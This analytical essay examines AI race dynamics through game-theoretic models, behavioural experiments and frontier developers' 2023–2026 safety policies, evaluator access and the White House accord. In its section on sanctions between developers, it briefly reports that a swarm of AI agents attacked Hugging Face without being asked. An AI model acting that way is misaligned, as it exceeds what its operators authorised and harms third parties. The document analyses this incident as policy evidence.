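Suppose everyone knows that the tenth round is the last, and developers decide whether to sanction only after they see a violation. In the tenth round, a sanction lowers an enforcer's payoff by 0.125 per target and can't influence later behaviour, so nobody imposes it. Every developer therefore gains 0.5 by dropping its constraints. In the ninth round, developers foresee that everyone will drop their constraints in the tenth whatever happens now, so sanctions are pointless then as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the threat of sanctions deters nobody in any round.

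The argument fails if developers commit to sanctions in advance, for instance through contracts with automatic penalties. Five enforcers are then in equilibrium even in a single round, because a deviator would save 0.5 but lose 4. The argument also fails if nobody knows which round will be the last, but developers must then multiply δ by the chance that the race continues, so the future counts for less. If δ is 0.9 a year and rivals take a year to respond, leading is worthwhile in the example as long as the race has less than a 56 percent chance of ending each year. If a cheater takes everything, the threshold for five firms is 0.8, so that chance must be below about 11 percent.

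A frontrunner may also respond to the prospect of sanctions by speeding up. In the race described by Han and colleagues, an unconstrained developer needs 67 rounds to finish and a compliant one needs 100. Sanctions that take effect in round 70 come too late to affect the unconstrained developer, and announcing them in round 50 gives a compliant developer in the lead a reason to drop its constraints. An enforcer would have to act early, when the danger is less obvious and the case for sanctions is weaker.

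All this assumes that the developer nearest the finish wants to continue. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that backward induction can favour restraint when that developer would rather stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. A firm whose rival has stopped continues only while the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the rate of disaster. If another year of development would raise profits by 20 percent but bring disaster at a rate of 25 percent a year, the firm stops.

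Before that point, each firm may fear that its rival will go on alone. Once they reach it, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. Nobody has to punish anyone, because the disaster makes continuing unattractive. But stopping is permanent in the model, whereas a real company could resume development, so its rivals might trust a pause less than a permanent stop.

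The result also depends on the firms seeing each other stop. If the news arrives too slowly, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. Trust also matters, because each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In a version where rational firms would rather stop from the outset if their rival did, low trust makes racing to disaster the only equilibrium. At intermediate trust, racing to disaster and stopping immediately are both equilibria. Faster detection can make things worse in this range, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop may prefer to wait for it instead of stopping first.

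In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research. With a constant risk of disaster, both prefer pacing if that risk exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down. For example, if racing together raises profits by 10 percent a year and safety research advances at half the racing speed, pacing is better for both once the risk is above 5 percent a year.

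A firm might still race to get ahead of its rival. When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. At intermediate risk, both can be equilibria. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The threat to resume racing can keep firms pacing, as in the agreement among compliers. This threat works less well if firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm that breaks the agreement can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

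States may reason in a similar way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause all work on superintelligence or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It varies the advantage of winning from nothing to everything. Uncertainty about the technology can leave a frontrunner unsure of winning, which gives it less reason to accept the risk. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

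### How many teams, and what they know

The best-known strategic model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include enforcement. Each of n teams chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

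Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

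s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
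|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When developers instead imitated one another and raced in pairs, a smaller industry made safety harder to establish. Whether fewer developers are safer therefore depends on how they make decisions.

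Knowledge of capabilities also tends to increase the danger. If the leading team knows everyone's capabilities, it can see how close its nearest rival is, and it cuts safety when the gap is small. At low µ and low enmity, though, full knowledge can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

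Later work has mostly added uncertainty or time. Fudenberg and Koh report that Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Fudenberg and Koh themselves object that in static models like that of Armstrong and colleagues, each team decides only once. A team then can't observe a rival and respond, so knowledge can help it judge how much safety to sacrifice but can't help it enforce an agreement.

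This explains much of the apparent disagreement about transparency. Knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a developer to cut safety, while knowing whether the rival has kept its safety constraints makes deterrence possible. An inspector could in principle report only whether a developer kept its constraints, by certifying that it met a standard without publishing its test scores. But this wouldn't work for an agreement to limit capabilities, because evidence that a rival has kept to the limit also shows how capable it is.

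## Experiments with small groups

Whether watching a rival makes a developer safer depends on how the developer makes decisions, which modellers have to assume. Experimenters can observe how people decide, often in groups of two to ten, about the size of the frontier AI industry. Most of the players are students or online workers playing for small sums, so applying the results to companies takes some care.

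### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, the lead author of the race models described earlier, paired up people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each participant ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

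Unsafe development also earned more in each round. When both players were safe, each earned 1 point, and when both were unsafe, each earned 2. When only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. But unsafe players also risked a setback, in which they would lose everything. Only players who won or tied the race faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

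The table gives the average earnings of players who never change their choice. The last column shows how often participants chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

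When the maximum risk was 90 percent, participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two safe players earn more than eight times as much as two unsafe ones at that risk. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a participant's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect unsafe choices. They found neither effect. Only the 10 percent treatment, which they added after seeing the first results, differed from the others.

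High risk may have deterred people so little because a single unsafe move carried little of it. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90 percent treatment, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Both players face this temptation, and a player who has fallen half a step behind needs an unsafe move just to draw level.

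Participants could see both their rival's progress and whether its last move had been safe. These two kinds of information had opposite effects in the models of the previous section. In the experiment, the rival's last move predicted participants' choices better than its progress did. In a regression that included both, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the participant would choose unsafely in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

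The evidence that a player's position matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates point the other way: players who were ahead were more likely to stay unsafe. Even the evidence for the rival's influence is inconclusive. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect narrowly misses significance, and a player's own last move is the stronger predictor. The apparent reaction to the rival may arise partly because some pairs were less safe than others throughout.

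Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these later analyses were exploratory and can't isolate the effect of one move on the next. Every treatment included a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave without competition. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a real safety failure can harm everyone.

If people do respond to a rival's last move, then, contrary to premise 4, a developer with foresight has something to anticipate, namely that its own unsafe move will make an unsafe response more likely. But the experiment included no sanctions, so it can't show whether a safe player could have deterred an unsafe one.

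Copying a rival's behaviour made no difference in Han and colleagues' first race model, because a developer that started safe and then copied its rival still lost the prize. It matters in the experiment's game because the loser escapes the risk. If a player that starts safe and then copies meets a rival that is always unsafe, over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the copier stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. The winner has 118.4 points but only a 10 percent chance of keeping them, so it averages 11.8. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han modelled, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at that level of risk, and two players who do this are safe in every round. The result would not hold if the catastrophe also harmed the loser.

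Participants were far less safe than this. With β = 2, the evolutionary version of the model, with a population of 100, predicts almost no unsafe choices at 90 percent. It comes closest to the data with β = 0.01 and an exploration rate of 5 percent. Since payoffs in this game can differ by about 100 points, this is again comparable to β = 1 in the enforcement example. The fit therefore suggests that chance played a large part in people's choices, which counts against premise 1, but it doesn't imply that payoffs were irrelevant. The fit is loose, though, because the model had only three treatments to match. Participants also couldn't see how other pairs were doing, so the imitation in the model did not happen in the experiment.

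### How many people can hold back

An experiment with pairs can't show what five players would do. Economists have varied the number of players mainly in Cournot markets, where firms can all earn more by producing less than at the Nash equilibrium. This restraint is collusion and harms customers, but it poses the same problem as holding back an unsafe product, because each firm gains if they all hold back and gains more if it alone does not.

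*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studied markets of two to five firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that the study found more restraint with two firms than with four, both in average output and in the number of markets that counted as collusive. Later researchers replicated the result. In another experiment without communication, restraint increased when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two.

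The pattern fits the theory of repeated price competition, in which firms need more patience to sustain a high price as their number grows. It also counts against premise 4, because players who only copied successful rivals, or who considered only the current period, would have no reason to produce less than the Nash output. The result is discouraging for AI because an industry of five firms is closer to the groups of four, which competed, than to the groups of two, which often limited their output. However, Pham and colleagues found no such trend among language models.

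Group size also affects the chance that a group contains a free-rider. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes pilot experiments in which groups of five students contributed generously to a common pool and rarely punished anyone, because most groups had no free-rider. The researchers switched to groups of ten, which nearly always had some. If one person in eight is inclined to free-ride, about half of all groups of five will have no free-rider, compared with about a quarter of groups of ten. A group of five developers could also happen to have none, but there is only one such group, and a single merger or change of leadership could change that.

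### Whom people copy

Imitation (premise 3) can lead to different results depending on whom people copy, which Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, argue matters more than how they copy. They had 162 people play a Cournot market in groups of three for 60 periods, without telling them how profits depended on output. Each population of nine players was split into three new groups every period. Each player kept one of three roles, which had no effect on profits but determined whose results the player could see. Some saw the results of the other members of their own group, some saw those of the players with the same role in the other two groups, and some saw both.

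Copying direct rivals leads to the competitive outcome, as in the earlier example with five firms, but copying players in other groups leads to the Nash equilibrium. If all nine players produce the Nash output, each earns 900. If one of them then raises its output by a step, it earns 864 and the other two in its group earn 720 each, so they would copy it. A player with the same role in another group sees only that higher output earned less than its own 900, so it has no reason to copy.

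The results matched this prediction. Players who saw only their own group competed hardest, those who saw only the other groups stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, and those who saw both were in between. As in pairwise comparison, people were more likely to copy when the difference in profit was larger. How often they copied ranged from no more than chance to almost always.

A frontier AI developer is in a similar position to the players who competed hardest. It can see how its four rivals are doing, but it can't compare itself with a company facing different rivals, because there is no second AI industry. The experiment is evidence that the spite effect, which premise 2 rules out, influences real people and not only simulated ones. But it probably exaggerates imitation, because people who don't know where their profits come from have little else to base their decisions on.

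Even under such conditions, imitation may not last. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a similar market that ran for 1,200 periods. Again the players didn't know the payoff function but could see every competitor's output and profit. They competed hard within the first 50 periods, as theory predicts. After about 100 periods output began to fall, and the players eventually colluded. Experiments of the usual length may therefore stop before people have learned to collude.

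In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues developed an experimental method for measuring how people revise their strategies. In a follow-up, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks*, each player had four neighbours, the same number as a developer's rivals in an industry of five. Players were more likely to switch strategies when the best-performing neighbour with the other strategy was further ahead. But they also switched often when all four neighbours shared their strategy and there was nobody to copy. These switches became less common over time but never rare. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory concentrates on low mutation rates, where such exploration is rare. In the five-developer example, however, frequent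 exploration barely changed the share of unconstrained developers.

The switches in the experiment may not have been random. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators can gain by defecting, so a player who works out their own payoff would switch without an example to copy, as under introspection dynamics. The evidence for imitation is also ambiguous, because a cooperator who starts defecting next to a successful defector may be copying success or may be tired of being exploited. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) wrote in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that there had been little or no evidence that people in such games imitate more successful opponents. They compared players who could see each other's payoffs with players who couldn't, because only the first group could be copying success.

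### Punishment over time

Players who can fine each other often cooperate more, but the fines and the cost of imposing them may use up the gains. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite several experiments in which groups often earned less when punishment was possible, including one by Fehr and Gächter (2000) that compared fixed groups with changing ones. But earnings tended to rise as these experiments went on, because people cooperated more and needed to punish less.

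In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 periods to test whether punishment eventually pays off. In the long game, players earned much more with punishment than without it, as Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. They contributed more and rarely had to punish, because the threat was enough. The replicator model leaves out this deterrence.

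Earnings fell sharply in the final round, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, because some players took chances and others punished without facing consequences. Gächter argued that the end of the experiment was a poor guide to real interactions. His argument is fair for most groups but weaker for developers in a race that ends.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) question whether the long-run gains would survive if punishment had lasting effects. In their example, a group of hunters punishes a member for not making an effort. Both he and the punisher then have less energy for the next day's hunt, so the group catches less food and becomes weaker still. People in experiments punish most in the early periods, so this damage could build up and cancel the later benefits. The direction of the effect is less clear for AI. A fine might force a careless developer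 to slow its most dangerous work, or the developer might make up the loss by cutting safety staff.

Baum and Richerson studied punishment over a longer time by replacing the players. Groups of ten students played for ten rounds. In one experiment, each group then left written advice for the next, and in the other, some members returned to play with newcomers. In every round, a player could put up to 50 cents into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Anyone could also pay to punish, and each punisher took 10 cents from every player who had contributed less than a chosen amount, usually the full 50 cents.

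A player who contributes the full 50 cents gets 10 back and so loses 40, which means four punishers are enough to cancel the gain from free-riding. With four punishers, a player comparing its own options would be indifferent between contributing and free-riding. But a free-rider among nine contributors would still earn 50 cents while each contributor earned 40, so an imitator would copy the free-rider until there was a fifth punisher.

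Punishment became common only when it was free or cost 1 cent. When it was free, about eight of the ten players punished. When it cost 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell low and then rose to between four and five in all four series of groups. That number is too close to both thresholds to show which comparison people were making. At higher costs, the average over the last three groups in each series was 1.0 punishers at 2 cents and 2.6 at 5 cents. The exact relationship between cost and punishment is uncertain because there were few series at each cost and the 5-cent groups punished more than the 2-cent groups.

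Even 5 cents is only an eighth of the 40-cent cost of a full contribution. In the enforcement example, an enforcer with one unconstrained rival gives up 0.125 to sanction it, which is an eighth of the alignment tax. With four such rivals, it gives up the equivalent of half the tax. If companies were as reluctant to pay as these students, few would enforce. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students because, like members of a punishment fund, they had to pay for punishment before knowing whether anyone would free-ride.

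In some series, punishment also declined before it recovered, even though they began with strong advice to punish or with groups that could punish for free. Baum and Richerson suggest that this decline may have established the need for punishment. The cycle of enforcers, compliers and unconstrained developers includes a similar lapse. Students lose a few cents while they relearn why they need punishment, but a lapse among AI developers might cause irreversible harm.

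Returning players could help to restore punishment, but as in the enforcement example, one supporter was not enough. When one returning player urged the group to punish, newcomers did so 14 percent of the time, the same as when nobody urged it. When two did, newcomers punished 38 percent of the time.

Players in this experiment could fine people who contributed too little, but not generous ones. In the earlier calculations, sanctions promoted safety only when careful developers were exempt from them, so this rule made the experiment a favourable test of punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis likewise consider the available punishment strategies an important feature of the experiment by Gächter and colleagues. Baum and Richerson warn that cooperation might evolve more slowly in societies where people punish cooperators.

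### From students to boards and governments

The amounts that people contributed or paid to punish in these experiments are poor estimates of what companies would spend. In Baum and Richerson's second experiment, students with no experience of the game contributed about 45 of their 50 cents. A company that answers to investors has less room for generosity, and more to lose from a mistake than a £2 prize. Experience may matter too. In one of the Cournot experiments, players held back output more with two firms than with three, but the effect was not significant among managers. This doesn't show that managers behave differently, since a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small sample.

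Results that follow from the players' situation are more likely to apply to companies. Like the players in the Cournot experiment, a board that sees only its direct rivals' results will find that aggressive companies look successful. Near the end of a race, it will also have less future cooperation to protect. But a board can hire people to work out the consequences of each option, so it should depend less on imitation than players who don't know the payoff function. Companies can also talk to each other, which most of the Cournot players couldn't do. Baum and Richerson report that in earlier experiments with groups of five, anonymous messages greatly increased contributions even though nothing in them could be enforced.

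Time is a larger obstacle, because the gains from punishment became clear in a game of 50 periods, and Cournot players needed about 100 periods to begin restricting output. A company that reviewed its safety policy every quarter would take 25 years to reach its hundredth period. Unless developers learn much faster than the players did, the early periods, when people competed hard and paid heavily for punishment, are the better guide.

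Elections replace a government's decision-makers, much as members were replaced in Baum and Richerson's series of groups. New ministers learn about earlier episodes from written advice and from officials who stayed, which is roughly how new members learned in the experiments. With either method, punishment continued through the turnover only when it cost the punisher 1 cent or nothing.

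## Frontier developers and states against the models' assumptions

Companies and governments publish safety policies, sign agreements and give reasons for what they do. This record is much messier than experimental data, but it concerns the actual players rather than students playing for small sums. It is also short, since the first safety policy of the current kind dates from September 2023.

### How many players there are

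CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that American officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026. In September, these six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others, so five of the six compete to build the leading models. The five include SpaceX, whose AI arm, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models.

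The number of players changes under other definitions. Anthropic (2026) names two companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that adopted safety frameworks soon after its own, making three including Anthropic. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic counted over 16 frontier companies that had committed to safety plans. If the players are the states in the current talks on AI, there are two. The table uses the payoffs from the enforcement example for each count, with β = 1.

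| Who counts as a player | Players | One enforcer takes over | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Developers with the earliest safety frameworks | 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Accord signatories that build leading models | 5 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| All accord signatories | 6 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Companies with safety commitments by early 2025 | 16 | 0.009 | 0.06 |

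The replicator equation is a reasonable approximation with 16 players, since a lone enforcer fails 99% of the time. It is a poor approximation with six or fewer, because premise 1 (that chance averages out) fails. The accord has no Chinese signatories. Adding two Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, to the five American ones would remove a lone enforcer's advantage over the neutral benchmark.

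Counting companies also ignores differences in power. Most developers depend on Nvidia's chips, and the American government can restrict who uses them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Perhaps only two or three players have enough control over computing power to seriously harm a developer, and one of them is a government. Premise 2, that no player noticeably affects another, is therefore even less plausible than the number of companies alone implies.

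### Entry and fast followers

The models also fix the number of developers. If two of the five enforce, each enforcer's payoff is 0.625 higher than an unconstrained rival's. If two more unconstrained developers then enter, each enforcer's payoff is 0.08 lower than a rival's, because enforcers have more rivals to sanction and each rival meets an enforcer less often. In the long run, with compliers in the model and rare exploration, an industry of seven is unconstrained 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an industry of five.

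New developers can enter by learning from the leaders. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A follower that catches up this way avoids much of the expense of research. If it then publishes its model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and try to remove its safety constraints.

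*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that few companies train frontier models but many more deploy them, and that it is unclear whether these deployers will adopt the accord. An industry with five trainers could therefore have thousands of deployers. Sanctions on the trainers affect the models they host themselves, but not copies that others already hold.

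Enforcement can also affect how many developers enter the market. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. In the models, such protection would help enforcement by keeping the number of rivals low. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would favour competition but also allow more entrants.

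### How safety policies spread

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, specified the safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain capabilities. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

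This resembles the imitation that premise 3 assumes, but pairwise comparison explains it poorly, because under that rule a developer must see that a rival is doing well before copying it. A few months were too short to show whether Anthropic's policy had benefited the company, especially since the policy dealt mainly with capabilities that models did not yet have. OpenAI was also the more successful company at the time, which under pairwise comparison makes it even less likely to copy Anthropic.

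The companies may also have responded to the same pressure. According to Crowell & Moring, President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments among AI companies in July and September 2023, and Anthropic's policy also dates from that September. Three developers each trying to satisfy the same government could well have produced similar documents without copying one another.

Anthropic says it hoped that announcing its policy would encourage other companies to introduce their own, which it calls a race to the top. Players in the replicator model can't anticipate others' responses in this way. Anthropic gave this account in 2026, so it may be tidier than the original reasoning, but other companies did introduce their own policies.

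In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how the race to the top works in recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

A rival that updates its policy after talking to a job candidate could be using imitation, because it learns that Anthropic's policy is succeeding. It could equally be using introspection, because a candidate who says "I would have joined you if you had done this" tells it what it would have earned under another policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits. He also points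 out that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence while it races to the top.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than accepting a large alignment tax. Anthropic reports that it could introduce ASL-3, its current main set of safeguards, alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. If τ doubled from 1 to 2 in the example, enforcement would need three developers instead of two to be advantageous, and a lone enforcer's chance of taking over would fall from 27 to about 6 percent. The spread of undemanding policies since 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether developers will adopt more demanding ones.

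Companies often revise their policies. The changelog of Anthropic's RSP lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every four months. That is close to the quarterly reviews that an earlier section used to estimate how long a policy change takes to spread. But major changes are rare in this record. Only one of the eight revisions, in February 2026, gave up the company's commitment to pause.

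### Pledges that depend on rivals

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In the terms of the finite-population models, Anthropic had promised to be a complier even among four unconstrained developers.

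Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures.

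The reasoning in Anthropic's policy is about how rivals would act. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. A developer that only copied successful rivals would have had to wait until it happened, so the policy is direct evidence against premise 4.

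OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements, which could mean relaxing its safeguards, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic also makes safety depend on rivals, but it starts from a lower commitment and may raise it.

The starting point matters because if five developers each promise to be safe once all the others are, they can all be safe or all be unconstrained without anybody breaking a promise. It also becomes harder to be confident about every rival as their number grows. If all rivals are in fact safe and a developer has an independent 90 percent chance of verifying this for each one, it can be sure of all of them 66 percent of the time when there are four, but only 21 percent of the time when there are fifteen.

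Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic would also no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The rule protects Anthropic from being overtaken, but it cannot restrain a whole industry because only one company can be in front. If all five companies adopted it, at most one would pause, and that company would resume once the second had nearly caught up.

Joint restraint therefore needs a way to check on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would also adopt the approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes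 Three-Step Plan*.

This is the clearest case of one developer moving first and a rival following. Altman may have pledged to match the offer because he thought it was a good idea, which is the reason he gave, or because he expected pressure from governments and the public if OpenAI refused. Either explanation is more plausible than imitation based on payoffs, because he made the pledge before anyone could have seen whether the offer benefited Anthropic.

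A pledge to match evaluators' access is still far from giving them equal access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

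These terms are meant to let rivals learn whether Anthropic follows its safety practices without learning exactly how capable its next model is. In the race models, these two kinds of information had opposite effects. They are hard to separate because, as a source told Reuters, facts that a company considers valuable secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. The companies choose their own evaluators, so a rival has some reason to doubt a favorable report.

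### Sanctions between developers

There seems to be no public case of one frontier developer giving up payoff to punish another for unsafe conduct. Developers could deny a careless rival access to their models or refuse to partner with it. Some may have done so privately, but a secret sanction would do little to deter anyone else.

The best opportunity so far to punish an unsafe developer came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei discussed the incident at length in his September essay, which is a form of public exposure, but he did not call for penalties against OpenAI. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. Companies that have had such incidents themselves are in an awkward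 position to punish others for them.

Recruitment comes closer to a sanction, since a company that loses candidates over its safety record is worse off. But Anthropic gives up nothing by hiring them. It gains staff its rivals wanted, which it would also want to do if it cared only about winning. Other careful developers can attract such candidates too, so they have no reason to leave the sanctioning to Anthropic. This makes recruitment much easier to sustain than the enforcement in the models, but also much less targeted. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

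Lobbying for binding rules is the closest a developer has come to paying for enforcement. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that Amodei now wants a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. These rules would also apply to Anthropic. A sceptic would read the same lobbying as a bid for protection from competitors, which Ferguson warned about, since a large company can comply more easily than a new one.

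An earlier section suggested judging a developer's motives by how it treats rivals that have already complied. Rules that apply the same standard to everybody pass this test in principle, because a safe rival escapes the penalty. The export controls that Amodei supports fail it, because they deny advanced chips to Chinese developers whether or not those developers are careful. His stated reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, differs from a wish for market share, but in the models' payoffs the controls look like an attack on every rival, safe or unsafe.

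Developers can also be sanctioned for slowing down. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development, and that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. In the five-developer example, the industry was safe only 27 percent of the time when any developer could sanction any other. If a court treated a joint pause as a cartel, the real industry would move closer to that case. Amodei acknowledges the problem when he writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

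Without sanctions, the example predicts that five imitators all comply only 2 percent of the time. Frontier companies have nonetheless adopted at least some safeguards. The alignment tax may have been small so far, as Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests, or customers, recruits and the prospect of regulation may have offset it. Either way, safety policies survived without peer punishment, so their survival is not evidence that it works.

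### The White House accord and state enforcement

The signatories of the one-page accord of September 2026 agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts lists as internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A signatory that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill.

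The White House said that at the December meeting the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. All of these deadlines fell after the meeting, so compliance had not yet been tested. The accord also differs from the pool punishment in the models because the companies do not pay into a fund that could penalise a member.

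States can do what the accord does not. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. A separate government task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI. A new Illinois law requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles.

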